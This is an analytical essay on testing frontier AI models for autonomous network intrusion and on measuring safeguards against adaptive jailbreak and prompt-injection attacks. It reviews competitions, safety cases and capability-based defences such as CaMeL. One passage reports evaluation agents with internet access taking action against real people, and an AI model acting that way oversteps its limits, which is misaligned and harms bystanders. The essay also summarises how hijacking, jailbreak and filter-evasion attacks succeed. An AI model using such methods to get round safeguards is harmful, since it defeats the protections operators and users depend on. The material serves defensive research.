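The range kept out GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, but not GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested in November. A set of controls can therefore lose most of its value within months because the adversary has a better agent. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompting, so the real difference between the models may be smaller.

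These success rates don't show why the newer models did better. Those models may have found paths that GPT-5.6 Sol never discovered, which would be a fall in C′, and a defender would respond by looking for missing paths. Or they may have got through controls that had stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be a fall in d, the strength of the control, and a defender would respond by strengthening existing controls.

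### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence about this network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate there were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. But AISI used the same network every time, and the model could have repeatedly exploited a single path that the defenders had missed. AISI could learn more by closing each path the model used and running the test again. If the model then failed, the defenders would have had one serious gap. If it kept succeeding with similar effort, that would be direct evidence that it can easily replace a blocked path with another.

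A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9 reports that AISI considers their starting point "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models could have broken in from outside, or how well controls at the edge of the network would have worked.

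The error may also have opened part of the path the models used, so the careful design may have failed partly because it was set up incorrectly. The error makes the test less clean but perhaps no less realistic, since Mandiant traced most real intrusions to basic human and systemic failures. The next version of the range will have starting points both outside and inside the network, so AISI can measure breaking in separately from moving around.

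AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public service, so its results show what an adversary could do without them, rather than what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on high-risk cybersecurity work. The range shows what the target's own controls would face from an adversary who had got past such restrictions.

The range was smaller than most company networks and had no internet connection, cloud systems or real users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) also notes that no security team was on duty. A smaller network is easier to explore, but it also contains fewer mistakes and fewer routes for an attack. The agents had no employees to deceive, for example. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. That is reasonable as a description of their abilities,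 but their success rate against real companies could be lower because defenders may be watching.

### The same models on separate tasks

Irregular, a company that tests AI models on security problems, used both methods in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, so the two can be compared. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra separate tasks as well as complete attack scenarios, which required planning, adaptation and recovery from failures.

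| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks: network attack (Irregular) | 94% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: finding and exploiting flaws (Irregular) | 85% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: evading detection (Irregular) | 51% | 52% |
| Complete attack scenarios (Irregular) | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

The newer model looks only somewhat better on the separate tasks, but its success rate on complete scenarios is more than twice as high, and the two models' results on Zero Energy are completely different. The gap is smaller on the separate tasks partly because GPT-5.6 Sol had little room to improve on the easier ones. Small improvements in the success rate at each step also compound over a long attack. An agent that completes each of ten steps 94% of the time completes all ten 54% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent that never fails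 a step.

The scenarios also test how well a model recovers after a step fails, which separate tasks barely measure. Irregular doesn't report how much of the improvement came from better recovery and how much from fewer failures. Still, GPT-6 Astra's results on separate tasks were a poor guide to its performance on Zero Energy.

OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the highest level in its safety framework, covers both kinds of ability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from beginning to end when given only a general goal. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

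Irregular's other results are less alarming for defenders. In a set of 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. But neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

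This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that the same model got through a hardened network every time. The most likely explanation is that each challenge in Irregular's set fixes the goal and the system to attack, while an intruder in a network can choose among many machines, accounts and permissions and needs only one combination that works. Strong individual products may therefore resist attack better than the networks they are part of, which is roughly what the attack-graph research would predict.

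A bottleneck analysis can also go out of date quickly. In the DeepMind tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded most often at avoiding detection and similar tasks (40%) and least often at exploiting flaws (about 6%). GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every exploitation task but only about half of the evasion tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the order has reversed. A defender who had relied on exploitation remaining difficult would now have to rely more on detection.

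### Adding a defender who responds

A live defender would change these tests in several ways, most obviously by making time matter, because a detected agent may lose its access before it finishes. If a security team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing and removing the agent, a run of 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would finish undetected about 1% of the time. A run of 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would do so about 20% of the time, and a run of 5 hours 18 minutes about 57% of the time.

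Both models have a perfect record on Zero Energy, but against this team the faster one would be nearly twenty times as likely to finish. The difference would be smaller if the faster model also left more traces per hour. The models in AISI's tests had little reason to hide, so they may be easier to detect than an agent whose operator has told it to be careful. Being careful would probably also slow the agent down.

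Defenders who respond can also change the network during the attack by closing an account or disconnecting a machine. The agent then has to find another path or give up. Running the same test with skilled people would allow a comparison between intruders with and without agents, which the records of crime and misuse don't provide. AISI said in April 2026 that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody watched the alerts and responded.

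Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports some early results from its research with the University of Naples Federico II and CYBER RANGES, a company that runs attack simulations. The researchers put an automated defender into the network to watch for intrusions and respond by closing ports and changing rules. The attacking agents' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up.

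This is encouraging evidence that a changing defence can stop agents that would get through a fixed one. But the results vary too widely to predict how well it would work on a particular network, and Alias Robotics has an interest in the outcome because it develops such defenders. Closing ports is also much easier on a simulated network than on a real one, where employees may be using them.

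## How safeguards are tested against an adversary who adapts

Zero Energy tested the Astra models without OpenAI's safeguards, so measuring how well safeguards resist attacks takes a different test. The usual method is to collect attacks that have worked before, run them all and report the share that succeed. Most of these attacks are jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do something its provider has tried to prevent) or prompt injections.

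A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks can understate the risk, because an adversary can use attacks that aren't in the set. The developers may also have trained the model on the same published attacks, in which case the test mostly measures how well it learned them. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and changes approach in response to it. Researchers who have run both kinds of test on the same system have usually found that adaptive attacks succeed much more often.

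### Attacks designed for a different target

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports one such comparison. CAISI staff tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by hiding instructions in the material it read during simulated office work. The best existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI staff then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model. When they tried these attacks on tasks they had held back, the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank, so an adversary might not need to know much about where an agent works.

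This version of the model had resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor, so anyone who tested only those attacks would have concluded that hijacking was becoming a smaller problem.

Attacks often fail when someone reuses them against a different model. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, saved 62 sequences of attacks that had each worked against one of three leading models, then replayed every sequence three times against all three. The replays worked 67% of the time against the original model and 12% against the other two. A fixed set of attacks always comes from earlier targets, so a new model can do well on it simply because it differs from those targets.

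### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; later published at USENIX Security 2026) made a much broader comparison. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

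The researchers used four kinds of attack. Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to improve an input. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks, receives a score for each one, and learns to write better ones. Search-based attacks keep the most promising attempts and vary them. Finally, more than 500 people attacked the defences in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to succeed.

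| How the defence works | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Uses a separate detector as a filter | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Runs a hidden check that attackers are not supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one, every case for the other |

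Two of the defences in the first row had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark. Attackers succeeded against one of the hidden checks 76% of the time when they knew nothing about it and 95% of the time when they knew its full design, which gives an idea of how much secrecy helped.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and deliberately did not measure how hard each defence was to beat. Their results show that a determined attacker can get through, but not that anyone can. A filter that takes a day of computing to defeat would count as a failure in this study but might still stop a casual scammer. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as a limited part of a defence because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

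These results are about *d*, the strength of a control in the attack-path models. The attacker had a fixed goal and kept changing the attack until it got through the defence, so nobody in the study had to find another path.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result on a smaller scale in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on two agents built on small open-weight models, using 100 test cases. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. Without a defence, one of the agents had followed the original planted instructions in only 9% of cases, so adapted attacks on that agent with a defence succeeded far more often than ordinary attacks without one. A detector that had caught 61% of the original attacks caught 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

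Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the inner workings of the agent and its defences. An adversary could have that access with an open-weight model, but normally not with a provider's private one. The exact rates may therefore not carry over to commercial agents.

### Repetition and learning

An adversary can succeed by repeating the same attack many times or by learning from each failure. CAISI tested repetition by running five kinds of hijacking attack 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts.

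If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The average rose only to 80% because the attack kept failing in some cases, however often the testers repeated it. An adversary who met one of those cases would have done better to change approach than to persist.

Jain and colleagues measured the effect of letting an attacker learn from earlier attempts. They wrote 21 scenarios in which one model performs a task, such as scoring a vendor or answering support tickets, while another controls some of the material the first model reads and tries to make it break a rule. Three leading models each played both roles, in 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see how the defender had responded in earlier ones, while the defender began each round with no memory of the others.

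| Defending model | Attacker succeeds in the first round | Attacker succeeds within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. In either version, a test that stopped after one round would have made all three models look almost perfectly secure. The success rates were still rising when the contests ended.

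An attacker with fifteen rounds also has more chances to succeed by luck, so Jain and colleagues ran a separate comparison on three scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while one with the same 15 attempts but no record of them succeeded in none. The numbers are small, but most of the improvement seems to have come from learning. This supports the concern about agents more directly than any success rate does, because an agent can read the result of a failed attempt and respond to it without tiring.

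Jain and colleagues used the same benchmark to test a narrow fix, an added paragraph telling the defending model to trust its original task description over later material that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 41% to 26%. In two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, successes fell from 23 of 90 to none. In a scenario about protecting a password, the attacker succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both before and after the change.

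An average across the six scenarios hides this difference. In the scenario easiest for the attacker, the success rate fell only from 73% to 62%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The new paragraph would have seriously hindered an adversary who had to succeed in one of the two authority scenarios, but would have had little effect on one who could choose any of the six.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

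Public competitions bring in many attackers with different ideas. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The company Gray Swan ran the competition with support from AISI and several AI companies, and offered $40,000 in prizes. In the 41 scenarios, the agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. To succeed, a participant generally had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing this in its final answer to the user.

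Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts (about one in 200) for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are useful for comparing models, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that they did not consistently track the models' capability. But a 0.5% rate understates the danger from an adversary who can make 200 attempts in an afternoon.

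Successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the competition. They would have leveled off if each model had only a few weaknesses and participants had used them up. But participants could reuse a successful idea in other scenarios, so the steady growth doesn't mean they kept finding new weaknesses.

In the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, participants found at least one successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, but on Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. They made about 12,000 attempts on Opus, an average of more than 300 per scenario, and none succeeded in the other 24. The model's resistance might have been enough to stop an adversary who had one of those 24 goals, but not one who was willing to substitute any of the 13 that could be achieved.

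Dziemian and colleagues also replayed the attacks that had worked on Opus against each of the other models, and between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. None of the successful attacks on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus. An adversary who can beat the strongest model can therefore expect to beat weaker ones with little extra work, but practising on a weak model is poor preparation for attacking a strong one.

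The participants could see the agent's whole conversation before the attack, and they knew exactly what action they had to cause. Real adversaries would usually have to find these things out, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt during a longer conversation with the agent.

Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a three-week bounty programme for attacks on agents as companies actually deploy them.

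### Time and money to get through

An adversary deciding whether to continue cares more about the effort success takes than about the success rate. Some testers now measure that effort directly, which can reveal progress that the success rate misses. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested. But the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes an increase from minutes to several hours.

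Even a fortyfold increase protects only the requests it applies to. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies said that companies had strengthened their models against only some kinds of misuse, and that other requests could take about ten minutes to get past the safeguards. The time also varied between providers, from about 30 minutes for some of the latest models to about five hours for others.

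Suppose two such models are equally good at the adversary's task. The five-hour safeguard then adds only half an hour to the adversary's work, because the adversary can get the same help from the other provider in that time. If the weaker safeguard were improved so that it took two hours to bypass, the stronger one would become more valuable without changing.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares what it would cost to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300.

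An adversary who finds a working attack may also be able to reuse it. If a jailbreak takes five hours to find and works for 100 requests, the search adds three minutes to each request. If the provider notices and closes the gap after three requests, the search adds 100 minutes to each. A useful test therefore has to measure how long a successful attack keeps working, as well as how long it takes to find.

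### Testing for substitution

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers a five-step process. They state what the safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards they plan to use, gather evidence that these are sufficient, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on the safeguards. The second step covers measures that stop users getting harmful help, measures that keep adversaries off the service, and measures that maintain both over time. AISI also recommends that outsiders gather or review some of the evidence.

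The requirement set in the first step greatly affects every later step. AISI's example, that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyber attacks with the model, describes an outcome. A requirement that the model refuse to write malware would cover only one technique, and a model could meet it perfectly while helping an adversary break in with stolen passwords.

Once the outcome is clear, testers have to list the paths to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in a report that they work from the kill chain and ATT&CK, state the skills and resources of each type of adversary, and update the list as real adversaries change their methods. It also suggests looking for bottlenecks where AI would help most. To account for substitution, the list should include what an adversary would do after failing at each bottleneck, such as using another provider's model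 or doing that stage by hand.

Developers could complete all five of AISI's steps and still test only one path. To measure substitution between paths, they could give testers a single goal, let them change path whenever they like, and compare their results with those of testers who must keep to the usual path.

| Situation | Hours to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2 |
| Safeguard in place, usual path only | 20 |
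| Safeguard in place, any path | 5 |

A test of the usual path would suggest that the safeguard adds 18 hours, but it adds only three. If the last two rows had shown nearly the same time, the testers would have found no useful way around the safeguard, and the developer would have more reason to treat that stage as a chokepoint. None of the safeguard tests described above makes this comparison.

The testers' budget can also affect the result. With ten hours each, the testers in the middle row would all have failed, and the developer might have reported that the safeguard held. Testers with any path open would have finished in half the time. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI gave a similar warning about tests of what models can do, writing that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

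Testers who are free to choose their path can also cause real damage, especially if they are agents. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because real attackers would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most of its testing. Evaluators will probably have to simulate or omit some paths, and report which ones they omitted.

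### Safety cases and the untested path

A developer can combine the results into a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, follows the UK Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The developer can argue either that the model cannot cause the harm or that safeguards reduce the risk enough. The first argument is hard to make for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, so the safety case for such a model now depends heavily on the second.

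*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might test its safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, a group of people paid to attack the system, then tries to get the model to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each red team member succeeds with and how long this takes.

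The developer puts those times into a model of the people who might misuse the system. Suppose a novice gets *Q* harmful requests answered per day when there are no safeguards, so that *r* requests take *r/Q* days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another *E(r)* days, the novice needs *r/Q + E(r)* days to make the same progress. The annual risk is then

*a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*,

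where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who invests *t* days, and *f(t)* describes how people's willingness to invest varies. Safeguards reduce the risk by making each level of *p* take longer to reach, so more people give up first.

Clymer and colleagues make three main claims. The first is that the model can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one path, which they call Y. The second is that the safeguards keep the risk from path Y low enough, and the third is that the developer will keep the safeguards in place. Most of the work supports the second claim, including the tests, the risk model and a plan to correct any problem within a month. The evidence for the first claim is experts' assessment of what the model can do.

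As a hypothetical example of experts missing a path, suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack that takes 20 days by path Y without safeguards, and 30 of them would persist that long. Safeguards add 40 days, and only three people would persist for 60. The safety case is therefore correct that safeguards on path Y reduce the number who get through from 30 to three. But path Z, which nobody tested, takes 28 days with the safeguards in place, and 22 people would persist that long. The true reduction is from 30 to 22, or about a quarter instead of nine-tenths.

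More testing on path Y would not reveal the mistake. Even if everyone working on this part of the argument did their job perfectly, the developer would still be wrong about the risk.

The risk model also leaves out substitution. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices will make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, and will just spend more time getting them answered. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but say that a developer can make all of them conservative. That is difficult for this assumption because an adversary who avoids the hardest requests will always do at least as well as one who insists on them, so the assumption makes safeguards look stronger than they are.

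Clymer and colleagues recognise that their method is harder to use when there are many routes to harm, as in computer security. They suggest testing tasks that should be especially easy to get past the safeguards, such as ones that resemble harmless work. If testers fail even on those, they would probably fail on the rest. This is a good way to avoid testing every route, but the developer has to know which tasks are easiest. The espionage group that misused Claude in 2025 got through with tasks that each looked legitimate, so the easiest task may be a long series of ordinary requests.

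The plan to correct problems within a month may also be too slow. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of the safeguards and found that the risk took three months to cross the threshold, but they considered attempts that take weeks or longer and left faster threats as an open problem. The FBI has described attacks using AI agents that gained privileged access in less than three hours.

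### Experts, banned accounts and unlisted paths

Expert testers may be much better than the adversaries a developer is worried about. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the Gray Swan competition. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the human participants succeeded in every case in a selected subset, compared with 69% for the automated search. But the human result came from a large group, and a single fraudster would not have all their ideas.

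Clymer and colleagues want testers to be more competent than the expected adversaries, so that if the risk estimate is wrong, it is too high. But they warn that overly cautious tests can raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit. A developer could reduce this problem by using testers with different levels of skill and reporting each group's results separately.

Novices can also reuse a skilled attacker's work. In the competition, one participant submitted a set of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Anyone who obtained them would have had much of that participant's success without the skill. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues allow their testers to look for jailbreaks online and buy them on black markets. The expert's result is a reasonable guide to the danger from novices if successful attacks spread faster than providers can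 block them. Otherwise, it probably overstates that danger.

Tests with unlimited attempts may overstate the risk in another way, because providers ban people who keep trying. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 200 attempts and the provider bans an account after ten. The adversary will need about 20 accounts for each success. If each account takes an hour to open, bans add about 20 hours to an attack that might otherwise take minutes. If the attack succeeded once in 12 attempts instead, two accounts would usually be enough. Bans therefore help most when the other safeguards are strong.

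In the main test, Clymer and colleagues tell testers when the provider would have banned them and add time to their score, because actual bans would waste testers' time and make the results erratic. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks for a new account. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises this approach of evaluating the safeguards separately and then combining the results. The combined figure will be too high if one trick defeats several safeguards at once.

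A defender that remembers earlier attempts can make repeated attacks less effective, even without banning the attacker. In one of Jain and colleagues' comparisons, the attacker succeeded in 57% of contests when the defender started afresh each round and in 31% when it could see the earlier rounds. But bans don't stop adversaries who hijack someone else's agent or run an open-weight model, so a test with unlimited attempts is closer to reality for them.

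The remaining objection, that no test can include every path, is correct. Nasr and colleagues accept that evaluators can't prove a defence is robust, and that the most they can do is try as hard as possible to break it and fail. A safety case that depends on a complete list of paths will therefore always have a gap.

More varied testers can narrow the gap. When Jain and colleagues combined the results of three attacking models, they found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single model. The three together also had three times as many contests, so some of the increase came from extra effort. Competitions and bounties bring in people who don't share the developer's assumptions. If these continue after release, the developer may learn of a new attack path before many adversaries do.

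Dziemian and colleagues also recommend relying less on the model's resistance and more on designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted material from deciding its actions. The developer of such a system doesn't have to predict every way someone might mislead the model, as long as a misled model lacks the authority to do serious harm.

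## Limiting the authority that any agent holds

Someone who misleads an agent gains only the authority that the agent already had. An assistant whose only permission is to read one calendar might leak the calendar, but it can't empty a bank account, whatever hidden instructions it receives. Computer scientists have worked on limits like this since the 1960s, because outsiders can mislead ordinary programs too.

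### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run its compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in the compiler's directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

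The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the customer's behalf. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. It has authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. The permissions in the story look like this:

| | Statistics file | Billing file | Customer's own file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | write | write | – |
| Customer | – | – | write |

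An access list is one column of this table. The operating system keeps it with the file and checks it to see who may do what to that file. When the compiler tried to write to the billing file, the system found the compiler on the list and allowed the write. The list does not distinguish a request that the compiler makes for itself from one that it makes for a customer.

With security capabilities, the compiler would hold a token only for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would hand over a token for the file that should receive it. The customer would have no token for the billing file to hand over, and typing the file's name wouldn't let the compiler write to it.

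Hardy also considered making the compiler check file names, but then the compiler would have had to be changed whenever someone added a sensitive file to the directory. Tymshare's rules for opening a file were already growing more complex, and the last version Hardy wrote down had fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each change tended to open a new security hole or break a legitimate program.

Researchers at MIT had described the basic idea two decades earlier. In their design, each running computation had a numbered list of the objects it could use and the actions permitted on each. A program referred to an object by its number on the list, so it could not refer to anything else.

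A list like this is one row of the table. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argued that the table is only a snapshot, which leaves out how programs refer to resources and how permissions change. They were answering the many people who had concluded that access lists and security capabilities were two ways of storing the same information. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

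Access lists usually name people's accounts, because nobody could keep them up to date for every program that starts and stops. A program therefore runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program uses without having to select it. If Alice starts an agent from her account and asks it to summarise one document, the agent can normally open every file that Alice can. In a system built on security capabilities, she could give it access to that document alone.

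### Taking paths away

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing protection. Least privilege, the best known, gives each program and user only the authority the task needs. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults require it to refuse access unless someone has granted it.

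Fail-safe defaults help explain why this approach resists substitution. A filter blocks only the attacks it can detect, so its designer has to anticipate each one. Someone who grants authority has to anticipate only what the task needs, because the system refuses everything else, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Mistakes also tend to be safer. If an administrator forgets to permit something, a legitimate task fails and a user soon complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition, as Saltzer and Schroeder point out, may go unnoticed in normal use.

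In the attack-path models, withholding authority from an agent removes connections from the graph. If no path to the goal remains, *C′*, the minimum cost of getting around the control, is infinite, and it doesn't matter how quickly the adversary can learn a new method or rephrase a request.

Security capabilities also make it easier to check whether a path remains. In the systems that Miller and colleagues favour, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice already has access to both. Exchanging tokens therefore cannot connect two previously unconnected groups. An administrator can trace the connections from an agent and find everything it might ever reach, without predicting what it will try.

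With access lists, it takes longer to find out whether there is any way a user could open a particular file. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, the administrator has to check whether a user called O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change the list, then whether O'Hara can change who may change the list, and so on. Ngo and others map chains like these in Active Directory.

Someone who hands over a security capability can still revoke it, though critics objected that this was impossible. Miller and colleagues describe an old way to do it. Instead of giving Bob direct access to Carol, Alice gives him access to a small program that forwards his messages to her. Alice can turn the program off at any time, which cuts off Bob and anyone he shared his access with. A user could lend an agent access to a mailbox for one task in the same way.

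### How CaMeL protects the plan

These ideas are hard to apply to a language model because the user's request and the untrusted material reach it as one stream of text. CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps them apart by using two models with a strict program between them. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the system using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

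1. A privileged model reads the request but none of the user's emails. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts an address from it and sends the reminder there.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the email can't make it send or delete anything.
3. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so its label marks it as untrusted.
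4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. In this case the policy allows messages only to trusted addresses. If Bob's address isn't one of them, the software can ask the user to approve the message.

Willison, who gave prompt injection its name, had proposed the division between the two models in 2023. DeepMind's researchers found that hidden instructions couldn't change the plan but could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant would then carry out the plan with the wrong recipient. The labels and policies deal with that problem.

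The "capabilities" in CaMeL's full name, "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", are the labels. They describe a piece of data and the policy determines how to handle it, whereas Hardy's tokens grant access by themselves.

Under CaMeL's guarantee, as defined in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, fix the agent's program in advance. Untrusted data can affect which branch the agent follows, but it can't add a branch. This holds even for wording that nobody has tested, because the planning model never reads the untrusted text. The planner therefore doesn't have to recognise an attack, unlike the filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated.

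### What the protection costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, chat service, bank and travel agency, and 35 goals that an attacker might pursue there. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run with an adapted version of CaMeL's released software. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's proposed alternative completed 59 but let some attacks through.

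Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's system than their own, so 29 may be too low. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also presents a rival to CaMeL, reports that far fewer tasks were completed when CaMeL's policy checks were on. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's creators, found a smaller loss on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent divides professional tasks among four others. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points across the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers ran CaMeL without security policies, so an organisation that used policies would probably see a larger drop.

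Some of the loss arises because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. Better documentation doesn't help when the right next step depends on what the agent reads. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise a problem report, discovers that the problem depends on another one, and decides to summarise both. The user would welcome this, but text from outside changed what the agent did.

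CaMeL also uses more computing. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, because a task may involve writing a program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model several times.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, since the planner can't know in advance what will be on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for everything it could foresee, such as a pop-up or a page that fails to load. The average plan grew to 213 lines of code with about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches on AgentDojo. The protected agent kept up to 57% of the unprotected agent's performance while using 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). For that result, a task counted as complete if any of five plans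 worked. With one plan per task, the protected agent kept 28%.

Researchers are trying to reduce these drawbacks. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, asks its planner for one step at a time and hides tool output from it. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), FIDES's policy forbids consequential actions once untrusted content is present, as well as sending confidential information to unauthorised places. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, FIDES performed about as well as CaMeL but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent because it consulted the planner at every step.

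*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which enforces the limits through a programming language's type system, the rules that reject an invalid program before it runs. TACIT doesn't need separate planning and reading models, and it completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL did.

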